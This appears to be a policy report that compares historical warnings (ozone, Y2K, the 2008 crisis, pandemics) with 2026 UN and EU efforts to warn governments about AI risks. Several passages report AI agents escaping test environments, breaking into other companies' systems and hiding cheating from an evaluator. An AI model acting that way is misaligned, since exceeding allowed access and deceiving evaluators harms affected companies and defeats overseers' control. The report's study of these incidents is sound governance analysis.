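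Some of the warnings began with the companies. In September 2026 Guterres said the world could not ignore the concerns of people on the front lines of AI, who thought development was outrunning their understanding of the risks (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). Anthropic had proposed that month that the leading developers find a coordinated way to pause work on advanced systems (Kurtenbach, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, 2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

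Incidents may have mattered more than any report. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines these cases. In September, US President Donald Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, and the Security Council discussed AI. The Paris and Bridgetown meetings followed in November. The order of events suggests that the break-ins worked as a focusing event, but timing alone cannot separate their effect from that of the companies' appeals, which came in the same few weeks, or of the UN gathering that brings world leaders together every September.

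National politics explains the differences between governments better than the warnings do. The United States and the EU had access to the same assessments. The EU passed a broad law and then delayed part of it, while the United States relied on agreements with companies and opposed a larger role for the UN. Governments also followed their own domestic pressures when they reacted to the early UN reports on the ozone layer.

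### Too early to judge, or process in place of action

Defenders of the UN's work can point out that it is new. The scientific panel has published only a preliminary report, and its next one is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Guterres gave governments until November 2027. The Vienna Convention of 1985 also required no cuts in CFCs, and a critic could have called it empty until the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, consider the dialogue a rare opportunity as other routes to international cooperation narrow. Countries that have never discussed AI together may need a few meetings before they can agree on limits.

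Critics can reply that some deadlines have already passed. The thresholds discussed in Seoul were due in February 2025, and 21 months later six governments were promising to develop a common framework, with no date set. In 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating it. Governments have been considering such weapons for more than a decade, so a lack of time is a poor excuse. Participants in Geneva also complained about the pace, and Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) records their call to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation.

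Diplomacy usually moves slowly compared with AI development. If the scientific panel is right that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, it will increase by a factor of three to eight during the year that Guterres has allowed. The ozone negotiators had time to correct a weak first agreement because chlorine built up in the stratosphere over decades.

The criticism that process has replaced action fits the governments' summits well, because three years after Bletchley governments still have no shared limits on risk. It is less fair to the UN panel and dialogue, which have done roughly what the advisory body asked of them, and it is wrong about the parts of the EU's law already in force. The law's postponed duties are already enacted and have a set date, so if the EU delays them again in December 2027, it will be difficult to blame the delay on the problem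 being new.

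## Which features of a warning went with action

The warnings about AI are too recent to show what kind of warning leads governments to act. The eight older cases are better evidence because governments have had years to respond. The cases also differ in how precise the request was, who had to pay and whether anyone had already been harmed.

The numbers in the first two rows of the table are levels of response, from 1 (none) to 5 (a measure in force).

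| | 2008 crisis | IMF regular advice | EU housing debt | Pandemic preparedness | Covid-19 alarm | Automation | Ozone layer | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response before harm** | 2 | 1 to 5 | 5 on many requests | 2 | 5, but mild | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Response after harm** | 5 | No single harm | No crash yet | 3 to 5 | 5, strict | No clear harm yet | 5 | Little harm came |
| **Specific request** | In part | Usually | Yes | Yes | Broad | Broad | Broad at first | Yes |
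| **Named addressee** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | All governments | All governments | All governments | All governments |
| **Deadline** | No | Yearly review | Yes | Yes | At once | No | Only in the treaty | Set by the calendar |
| **Duty to reply** | No | No | Yes | No | For travel curbs only | No | Only in the treaty | To auditors and regulators |
| **Cost, and who bears it** | High: banks, borrowers | Varies | Moderate: banks, home buyers | Low: taxpayers | Very high: almost everyone | Moderate: taxpayers | Moderate: chemical companies, customers | High: computer owners |
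| **Available remedy** | Disputed | Usually | Yes | In part | Yes, but harsh | Uncertain | For some uses | Yes |
| **Organised opposition** | Officials disagreed | Varies | Some governments | Little | Little at first | Little | Strong until 1986 | Little |
| **Visible harm before the main action** | Crash | Varies | No | Ebola | Deaths in Italy | No | Ozone hole, cause unproven | Minor glitches |

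*The entries are judgements made for this report. For pandemic preparedness, "harm" means the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.*

### Precise requests, deadlines and replies

In these cases, the precision of a warning's requests did not predict whether it succeeded. The 2011 pandemic review named a leader and a rough deadline for each recommendation and put a price on the emergency fund, yet governments still had not set up the fund four years later. In 1980 UNEP asked countries to use less of two CFCs without saying how much less or by when, and that request was an early step towards the most successful treaty of the eight cases. The ozone negotiators later agreed on exact cuts, but any law has to specify what it requires, so this does not show that the original warning needed the same detail.

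Whether a warning was addressed to someone specific made no clear difference to action either. The IMF addresses its advice to one government at a time, and governments follow about half of it, usually only in part. The warnings about the year 2000 computer bug were addressed to everyone, and they also led to action.

Deadlines seem to have helped only where missing them had serious consequences. The pandemic panels chose their own dates, and governments faced no penalty for missing them. Nobody could move the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000, and a company that missed it risked losing its payroll system or its auditor's approval.

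Only the ESRB's recommendations came with a general duty to reply to the body that issued them. Governments did more about housing debt than about pandemics, although both sets of requests were specific and dated. But the ESRB often asked for steps that a bank supervisor could take alone, while the pandemic panels needed finance ministries to pay.

The housing warnings offer a more useful comparison. Seven of the eight countries in the ESRB's first round of warnings later received recommendations. In 2019 the ESRB warned five more countries and asked them to report back within a year, and only one of them later received a recommendation. The request for a report may have helped, but the second group had also seen the ESRB follow its first warnings with recommendations, and the ESRB itself judged both groups' responses.

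### Visible harm, costs and remedies

The most consistent pattern in the table is that large measures followed visible harm. Basel III followed the crash, the emergency health fund followed Ebola, most lockdowns followed the deaths in Italy, and the Montreal Protocol followed the report of the ozone hole. The main exception is the year 2000 repairs, on which owners spent hundreds of billions of dollars when they had seen nothing worse than glitches.

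Harm did not always prompt action, either. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, the Federal Reserve hardly mentioned the episode in its public documents.

People may also react to harm they can easily picture. Sunstein reports that American shoppers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, years before anyone detected ozone loss. He thinks this was partly because skin cancer is easy to imagine and partly because giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. Most Europeans were fairly indifferent to the same science, so a vivid danger did not guarantee a reaction.

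The total cost of a measure was a poor predictor of whether a warning led to action. Preparing for pandemics was one of the cheapest requests, yet it got less action than the year 2000 repairs, which were among the most expensive. The difference was that computer owners would bear much of the loss from inaction themselves, while much of the benefit of preparing for a pandemic went to other countries and later governments.

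The response to the WHO's Ebola alarm in 2014 is the clearest test of this, because every government received the same warning. Governments quickly imposed travel bans against the WHO's advice, because the bans were cheap and seemed to protect their own citizens. They were slower to send help.

The housing recommendations are another test with the same institution, format and duty to reply. Countries acted on most of the items about bank capital but on fewer than half of those about limits on borrowers, which voters would have noticed.

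Whether a remedy was available also mattered. The best comparison is between CFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide. The same treaty covered both, but American strawberry growers said they could not replace methyl bromide. However, companies can also look for a remedy because they expect action, as DuPont's on-and-off search for CFC substitutes showed.

Stronger organised opposition did not consistently go with less action. The ozone negotiators faced the strongest opposition and succeeded, though the chemical industry probably delayed the treaty by several years. Hardly anyone campaigned against pandemic preparedness, but governments were already putting off spending on it.

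### Warnings of war and the role of political will

These comparisons are mostly about the situation of the government that receives a warning. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue in *Warning about War* that the warners matter too. Their book is one of the most thorough studies of why some warnings persuade people and others do not.

The researchers compared warnings about four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in western Sudan in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings went to three states (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three organisations (the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). They came from diplomats and intelligence analysts inside these institutions, and from journalists and campaign groups outside them.

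The chapter on campaign groups, *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), draws on interviews with 154 people from such groups and think tanks, and with another 127 journalists and officials. It also analyses the public warnings of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Crisis Group across six conflicts, and includes a survey of officials and analysts who receive warnings.

The usual explanation for inaction is a lack of political will: leaders knew what was coming and chose to do nothing. The researchers think this assumes too much about what leaders had been told. In their concluding chapter, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, report that most official analyses did not clearly present themselves as warnings, or buried the warning in hedges and routine reporting. They identify six main influences on whether a warning persuades:

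- how hard the conflict was to diagnose
- how much the government had at stake in the country
- the ability and credibility of the officials who warned
- whether a few highly credible outsiders took up the cause
- how many other matters were competing for attention
- what policy the government already favoured

Only two of these, the officials' credibility and the outsiders' involvement, are about the warners. The other four describe the conflict or the recipient. The list is therefore consistent with a large role for political will, or at least for circumstances a warner cannot change. The chapter on Rwanda makes a similarly balanced claim, that persuasion was "no less of a problem" than the will and ability to respond.

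Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reports that decision-makers tended to know the most successful warners personally, respect their record and share their political outlook. These warners understood what the decision-makers cared about and were willing to take professional risks. In one of the most successful warnings in the study, the warner pointed out how an escalating conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the leader's chances of re-election. This shows skill, but it could also be used to argue that action depends on political will, since the warning worked by giving a politician a selfish reason to act.

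Rajan's 2005 speech met only some of these conditions. He had a strong reputation and a detailed argument, but he was telling central bankers that a financial system they admired had become more dangerous. Kohn understood the argument and disagreed with it. The policy that the Federal Reserve already favoured better explains his response, since the warning was clear and officials were not ignoring a danger they privately accepted.

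In other cases the recipients accepted the warning and still did not act. The Dutch government did not dispute the risk from large mortgages, but it gave priority to helping first-time buyers. The IMF's figures on its regular advice suggest that this is common, since governments had usually not objected to the recommendations they later ignored. Failure to persuade governments is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for most of this inaction.

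The war study's design may also make political will look less important than it is. *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) studies six recipients, deliberately chosen from those that had already committed themselves to preventing conflict. If all the recipients have some political will, differences between warnings will seem to matter more. The study is good evidence about how to persuade a fairly willing government, but it can't show how far a skilful warning would move an unwilling one. Meyer accepts that unreceptive leaders may be the key explanation in the end.

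Past experience affects how recipients understand a warning. Meyer thinks lessons from the recent war in neighbouring Kosovo helped preventive action in Macedonia in 2001. By early 2020, European officials had planned for influenza, and many remembered the accusation that Britain had overreacted to H1N1 in 2009. Governments in Asia had more dangerous viruses in mind, which helps explain why they responded differently to the same WHO alarm.

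The researchers' advice on whether warnings should include recommendations is less settled. Meyer says the best warnings include steps a government can take today, and gives the example of an Imperial College model that showed British officials how deaths might change under each policy they were discussing. But people who propose something officials consider impossible can lose credibility, and British officials at first thought a lockdown was inconceivable. In their earlier article, Meyer and Otto advised organisations that could not offer credible recommendations to concentrate on high-quality reporting. The automation warnings fit this advice, since the OECD's and the IMF's general calls for more training added little to what labour ministries already knew.

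### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Research on environmental assessments reached a similar conclusion. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, introduce nine case studies on subjects from climate change to water management. They first expected the content of the reports to explain most of their influence, but after a first round of research they decided that the process of producing an assessment mattered more than the published report.

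They argue that the people who might use an assessment must find it relevant to a decision they face, credible and legitimate. Users find it credible if they trust the science, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns. Because these are users' opinions, one government may accept an assessment that another distrusts. Efforts to meet one condition can also make another harder to meet. For example, adding government representatives to a panel may make the process seem fairer but the science seem less independent.

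Other researchers have used much the same tests. *Volcano alert level systems* cites work by Cash and colleagues that drew on more than 30 case studies, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the idea to the WHO's expert committees.

The ozone assessments did well on credibility, relevance and legitimacy. The single international review made the science more credible, and the engineers on the technology panel kept its advice relevant to factories. The automation estimates were less relevant because they gave labour ministries little help with particular decisions. During the H1N1 pandemic, the WHO damaged its legitimacy by keeping its advisers' names secret.

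Clark and colleagues say that relevance, scientific credibility and fairness are probably all necessary but not sufficient. The 2019 pandemic preparedness report is consistent with this. Governments had little reason to think it irrelevant, unscientific or unfair, but the report found that countries had carried out much of the earlier advice poorly or not at all.

In one of the book's case studies, Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in central and eastern Europe largely because the political context changed. In another, Wendy Torrance gave a similar explanation for why a 1985 climate assessment succeeded where earlier ones had not. Liliana Andonova, by contrast, compared Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments commissioned by the EU and the World Bank, and attributed the differences to how the assessments were carried out. As former communist countries,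 Poland and Bulgaria are more alike than most pairs compared in this kind of research, so her result is some of the better evidence that the way an assessment is carried out affects the response.

The theory is hard to test because a researcher who knows that a warning failed can easily conclude that its users found it irrelevant. A fair test would ask users whether a warning is relevant before they choose whether to act. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and say they set out to explore propositions and leave the testing to others.

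### Do governments only follow easy advice?

A more sceptical explanation is that features of the warning hardly matter. If an institution mostly recommends cheap measures that governments already intend to take, most of its recommendations will be adopted even though it has almost no influence.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts few wrong notes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and Downs and his colleagues think most treaties ask for only small changes from what countries would have done anyway.

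Their model shows why more ambitious agreements are rarer. In it, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. Each is tempted to keep its own tariff high while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cut gets larger. The only penalty is that the other country raises its tariffs again. The penalty has to last two periods to sustain a 5 percent cut, and even a permanent penalty cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the implication is that a high rate of compliance means little unless we know how much the agreement demanded.

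This explains the IMF's record fairly well, since governments were much more likely to follow advice that matched their existing plans. It also fits part of the housing case. The measures the ESRB recommended to Luxembourg in 2019 included a legal framework for limits on borrowers. The Luxembourg news outlet Delano described this framework as already proposed but not yet adopted.

Researchers disagree about whether it explains the ozone treaty. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each country following its own interests. Countries' cuts rose almost in a straight line with national income, as the paper's theory predicted. Sunstein relies on this study when he says that many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required.

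Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that much of the emissions data consisted of estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The estimation method also seems to have created the link with income. When he repeated the analysis with UNEP's data, the straight-line relationship did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the data Murdoch and Sandler had used. That is a reasonable point about what governments believed, but it doesn't establish how much they cut. Wagner's objection is stronger, so the claim that the treaty merely recorded voluntary cuts is doubtful.

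National interest still mattered. Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Both followed international scientific assessments of a danger that would last for generations, and needed many countries to act. Montreal was a bargain for the United States, but prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would be a bad deal. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone in 1987, and 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty like Kyoto ten years later.

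In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012) disputes that cost-benefit analysis decided American policy. He credits a coalition of scientists and officials who overcame White House resistance, helped by manufacturers who wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. He bases much of this on Benedick's history of the negotiations, but Sunstein quotes the same book, where Benedick calls a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers "a major break" in the dispute within the administration. The two accounts are compatible if the coalition won partly because cost-benefit analysis supported its position.

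The sceptical explanation is weakest on timing. Americans and Europeans had about as much to lose from skin cancer in 1980 as in 1987, but in 1980 European governments were not planning to halve their use of CFCs. By 1987 what people knew about the danger had changed, partly because of the international review that UNEP and the WMO helped to organise. Even if governments act only when they think it is in their interest, a warning can change their view of what that interest is.

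### What eight cases can prove

Even if each of the eight features in the table were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 256 ways, so eight cases cover very few of them. Several features also appear together. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date, a repair that engineers could test and owners who would suffer if they neglected it. No other case had all three, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The ESRB likewise combined precise requests, deadlines and a duty to reply.

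Hindsight also affects the table, because it is easier to say that a remedy was available once everyone knows which ones worked. A better method would be to have several people who did not know what happened next rate each warning separately, using the original documents.

Even with more cases, it would be hard to tell whether precise requests lead to action, because an institution may make its most precise requests when it already knows that governments are ready to listen. Similarly, Simmons, a political scientist who reviewed research on treaty violations, notes that it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from the purpose for which governments wrote it.

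With a small set of cases, it is easier to disprove a rule than to establish one, so the most secure findings are negative. One clear failure shows that precise requests do not guarantee action, but measuring how much they improve the odds would take many cases.

| Finding | How secure | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A precise request with an addressee and a deadline is not enough | High | Records showing that governments began work on the pandemic panels' requests on time |
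| Costly action can come before visible harm | High | Proof that most year 2000 spending went on upgrades that owners had already planned |
| Those who would suffer most of the harm themselves act more readily | Fairly high | Several expensive measures that governments took mainly to protect other countries |
| Large measures tend to follow visible harm | Fairly high as a pattern, lower as a cause | A full list of comparable disasters, most of which led to no reform |
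| A proven remedy speeds up action | Moderate | Evidence that growers had a good substitute for methyl bromide by 2005 and simply lobbied to avoid it |
| Recipients respond more to warnings that fit their experience or come from people they trust | Moderate | A comparison of equally exposed countries in which experience of SARS made no difference in 2020 |
| A duty to reply leads to more action | Low | Equal tightening of mortgage rules in similar countries that the ESRB never warned |

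Stronger wording is not on the list because none of the cases tests it well. The most likely examples of it leading to action are the WHO's use of the word "pandemic" in 2020 and its travel warnings over SARS, but other explanations fit both at least as well.

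## How multilateral bodies could warn about AI more effectively

In the earlier cases, action was associated with dangers that became visible or had a fixed date. International institutions can't control either condition, but they can choose what to ask for, whom to ask and what evidence to collect. The right choices for AI depend partly on how it differs from those cases.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

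"AI risk" covers several dangers, including an investment bust, cyberattacks, job losses and the loss of human control. A bust would be a financial crisis, for which regulators already have rules. A company that leaves its software open to attack bears much of the loss itself, as computer owners did in 1999. If a developer lost control of a system, most of the harm could fall on other people, which makes the problem more like pandemic preparedness. People still act more readily to protect themselves, but that lesson has to be applied to each danger separately.

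The ozone case suggested that one authoritative review can settle scientific disputes. That lesson is weaker for AI because reviewers depend on companies for much of their data, whereas scientists could measure ozone-destroying chemicals in the air without asking the manufacturers. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines a 2026 incident using disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models), an investigation by the research group METR and wider research. Between May and July that year, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They also broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

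The ozone treaty started weak, and governments had years to tighten it. AI is changing too quickly for them to count on having that long, so the treaty gives less support for starting with a vague agreement on AI. Rapid change also makes precise technical demands riskier, because a rule written for today's models may not suit next year's.

Rivalry makes it harder to apply another lesson from ozone to AI, that trade restrictions can bring reluctant countries into a treaty. Those restrictions worked because most large producers had already joined. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the United States opposes international AI rules and that President Trump has dismissed AI's existential risks as a "hoax". The EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. A group without the main AI powers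 could not threaten to cut anyone off from advanced models. American policy may change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

The expected benefits of AI are also much larger than those of CFCs. UN News (2026) reported that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The credit boom before 2008 is a better comparison, because officials had years of good results to weigh against a warning. With AI, it matters even more who loses when a government acts on a warning, because a government that slows AI gives up gains that voters can already see.

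Engineers knew how to fix the Y2K bug, but specialists disagree about how to make advanced AI safe. Institutions therefore can't speed up action by pointing to a proven remedy. They can still ask for steps that would be useful under almost any remedy, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test models.

### The EU's qualified alerts

The EU has a formal channel for scientists' warnings about AI. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for "systemic risk". Providers of models that meet those criteria have extra duties.

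The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members of the panel may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of all members must approve it, which means at least 31 of the current 60.
3. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
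5. The office must then either launch a measure or close the alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes from the provider.

The office therefore has to make a decision, but it doesn't have to act. Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, in the preamble, is more definite and states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The office also doesn't have to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must do so when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help. The list of documents that the panel's secretariat has to publish doesn't mention alerts.

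No qualified alert from the AI Act's scientific panel appears to have become public by late November 2026. The panel might have sent one privately, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, does not mention any. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, ten months into that year.

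The lack of a public alert is not much of a failure so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents, so the AI Office did not need an alert to learn about them. The panel also had useful influence without relying on the alert procedure. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the office's information requests to both companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

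A danger that the company has not disclosed will be a harder test. The office might also be unsure of its powers, because the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Separating the science from the request

The UN's scientific panel has a much narrower mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) excludes military AI from the panel's work and calls for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, along with shorter briefs.

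| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 60 experts, chosen by the Commission | 40 experts, chosen by the General Assembly |
| **Ties to AI companies** | Members may not work for a provider | Members must disclose conflicts of interest |
| **Policy advice** | May give opinions and recommendations | None |
| **Company data** | Can ask the AI Office to demand it | No power to demand it |
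| **Required response** | AI Office acts on an alert or closes it | None from governments |

The argument for keeping the UN panel out of policy is that a government can accept a finding even if it dislikes the remedy someone else proposes. The ozone scientists worked this way, leaving the call for cuts to UNEP's director. But the separation is hard to maintain. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, published on 21 September 2026, reviewed options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), nevertheless quoted a member saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service headlined its story "UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance" (Global Issues, 2026).

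Two days later Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked the Security Council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but a government that opposes licensing could now more easily dismiss the brief as part of a campaign. The co-chairs could leave such requests to the Secretary-General, but they would lose real influence, because credible individuals are among those most likely to persuade governments, and few AI scientists are better known than Bengio.

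A finding stated in a neutral tone can still be political. Salvaggio argues that the UN panel's apparent attempt at neutrality was itself political because it drew attention away from the people who design AI. Choosing what to study and how to define it always involves judgements that affect policy. Separating findings from requests is still worthwhile because it makes clear which statements rest on evidence and which on preferences.

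Governments could make the findings of the UN's AI panel more legitimate by approving them, as they do with summaries of the UN's climate reports. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that climate assessments take six to seven years and that approval has become harder as the subject has become more political. The AI panel works faster, but its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

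### Getting evidence from companies

A panel that relies on voluntary disclosure will learn mostly what companies choose to reveal. The EU's experts can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a provider if at least a third of them agree. The office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and only the panel members appointed to the task may see the material.

Civil society groups want the EU to check companies' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, gives computing power and test results as examples of what to verify.

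Access to confidential information can make it harder for experts to warn the public. The EU's experts must keep such information secret, so those who see the best evidence may be unable to publish it. Governments would then have to trust a warning that outsiders can't check. One compromise would be to publish the conclusion, the type of evidence and the number of experts who disagreed, while keeping the company's documents private.

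### Requests, triggers and replies

A warning that covers one risk and makes one request of a specific recipient is useful mainly because anyone can check the response. It will not necessarily lead to action, as the pandemic panels found. The main drawback is that a government can satisfy the request while the wider danger grows. Naming a country may also provoke it, but a request to "all governments" lets each one wait for the others.

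Agreeing on a trigger in advance can save time once a danger appears. The 100 Days Mission started its countdown as soon as the WHO declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a rough substitute. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after four years they could match a model at the threshold with one-sixteenth of the calculations. The Commission can reduce this problem by designating models for other reasons, such as their capabilities or number of users. A badly chosen trigger can also do harm. The strict conditions of the World Bank's pandemic insurance, for example, delayed payment.

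Requiring recipients of a warning to act or publicly explain why they haven't would reveal who had ignored it. The EU could require its own AI Office to publish a short reason, with trade secrets removed, whenever it closes an alert. At the UN, governments would first have to agree to such a duty. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a system in which governments assess risks themselves and report to the UN, which compiles the results and may ask further questions. The WHO and the International Civil Aviation Organization already use versions of this system. But countries that reject the UN's authority over AI could refuse to join, and the housing grades show that assessors may accept weak explanations from countries that do join.

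Graded alarms would let an institution report a worrying sign without declaring an emergency. At a low level, it might ask companies for information, at a middle level for outside tests, and at the highest for a pause in using a model. The grades would have to reflect severity as well as spread, unlike the WHO's pandemic phases in 2009. Even then, governments might ignore everything below the top level. The EU instead has one type of alert and a range of possible responses, from information requests to fines and removal from the market. This avoids arguments over which level to declare, but the public learns less about how serious the danger is.

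### Rewriting a general warning

In July 2026 Guterres said his message to governments was "do not wait". The statement conveys urgency but doesn't specify what governments should do. A more specific version, based on the panel's later brief, might read as follows:

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The UN's scientific panel has found that stopping these agents does not prove that people can keep control of more capable ones. The United States, China and the European Union should each require AI developers to report any such incident to a public authority within three days of discovering it. By 31 December 2027, each should either have the rule in force or publish its reasons for not adopting one.

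*The requests, the deadlines and the choice of addressees are illustrative.*

On 1 January 2028, anyone could check which of the three had acted. The reports would be useful whatever safeguards governments later chose because, as the panel points out, no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The request would also reveal differences between the three. The EU, for example, already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so it might only need to settle whether that duty covers escapes during testing.

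But the new version leaves out fraud, job losses, financial risk and dangers nobody has identified yet. It offers nothing to the many countries that have no advanced AI developers and mainly want access to the technology. A reporting rule also takes effect only after an escape, and only if the company notices it. The agents in the OpenAI tests tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator. Governments might adopt this fairly easy measure and decide they have done enough. The Secretary-General could keep the general appeal for speeches and attach the specific request in writing, though news reports might still mention only the appeal.

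### The costs of warning more often

Even a good panel will raise many false alarms if serious dangers are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and compare two imaginary panels.

| | Cautious panel | Strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models flagged** | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| **Safe models flagged** | 98 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | 16% | 38% |
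| **Dangerous models missed** | 2 | 8 |

The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. 98 mistakes may be tolerable if each alarm leads to two weeks of private checks, but they would be very expensive if each one takes a product off the market. This supports the EU's use of confidential alerts, which can be wrong without causing a public scare, but it must be weighed against the case for publishing them.

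Frequent public warnings could also lead people to stop listening. The earlier cases provide little firm evidence of this, since a lasting effect from the H1N1 dispute is plausible but unproven. Still, institutions could reduce the risk by publishing a record of their past warnings, including those that proved wrong.

An institution that gives blunt warnings may lose its access to governments. The UN panel runs a greater risk of this than the EU's because it has no legal power to demand information. But avoiding criticism doesn't guarantee access. Before 2008 the IMF praised American regulation, and the US government still refused its request for a full financial assessment.

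A persuasive warning can also lead to bad rules. Governments that acted on the OECD's 2018 automation estimates might have retrained factory workers for office jobs that AI now threatens. Licensing advanced AI might prevent serious harm, but it could also protect large developers from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Institutions could first ask for easily reversed measures, although these may be too weak if a danger develops quickly. They could also ask governments to review new rules regularly, as the ozone treaty's members do at least every four years. AI rules would need more frequent reviews, which require expert staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers took effect.
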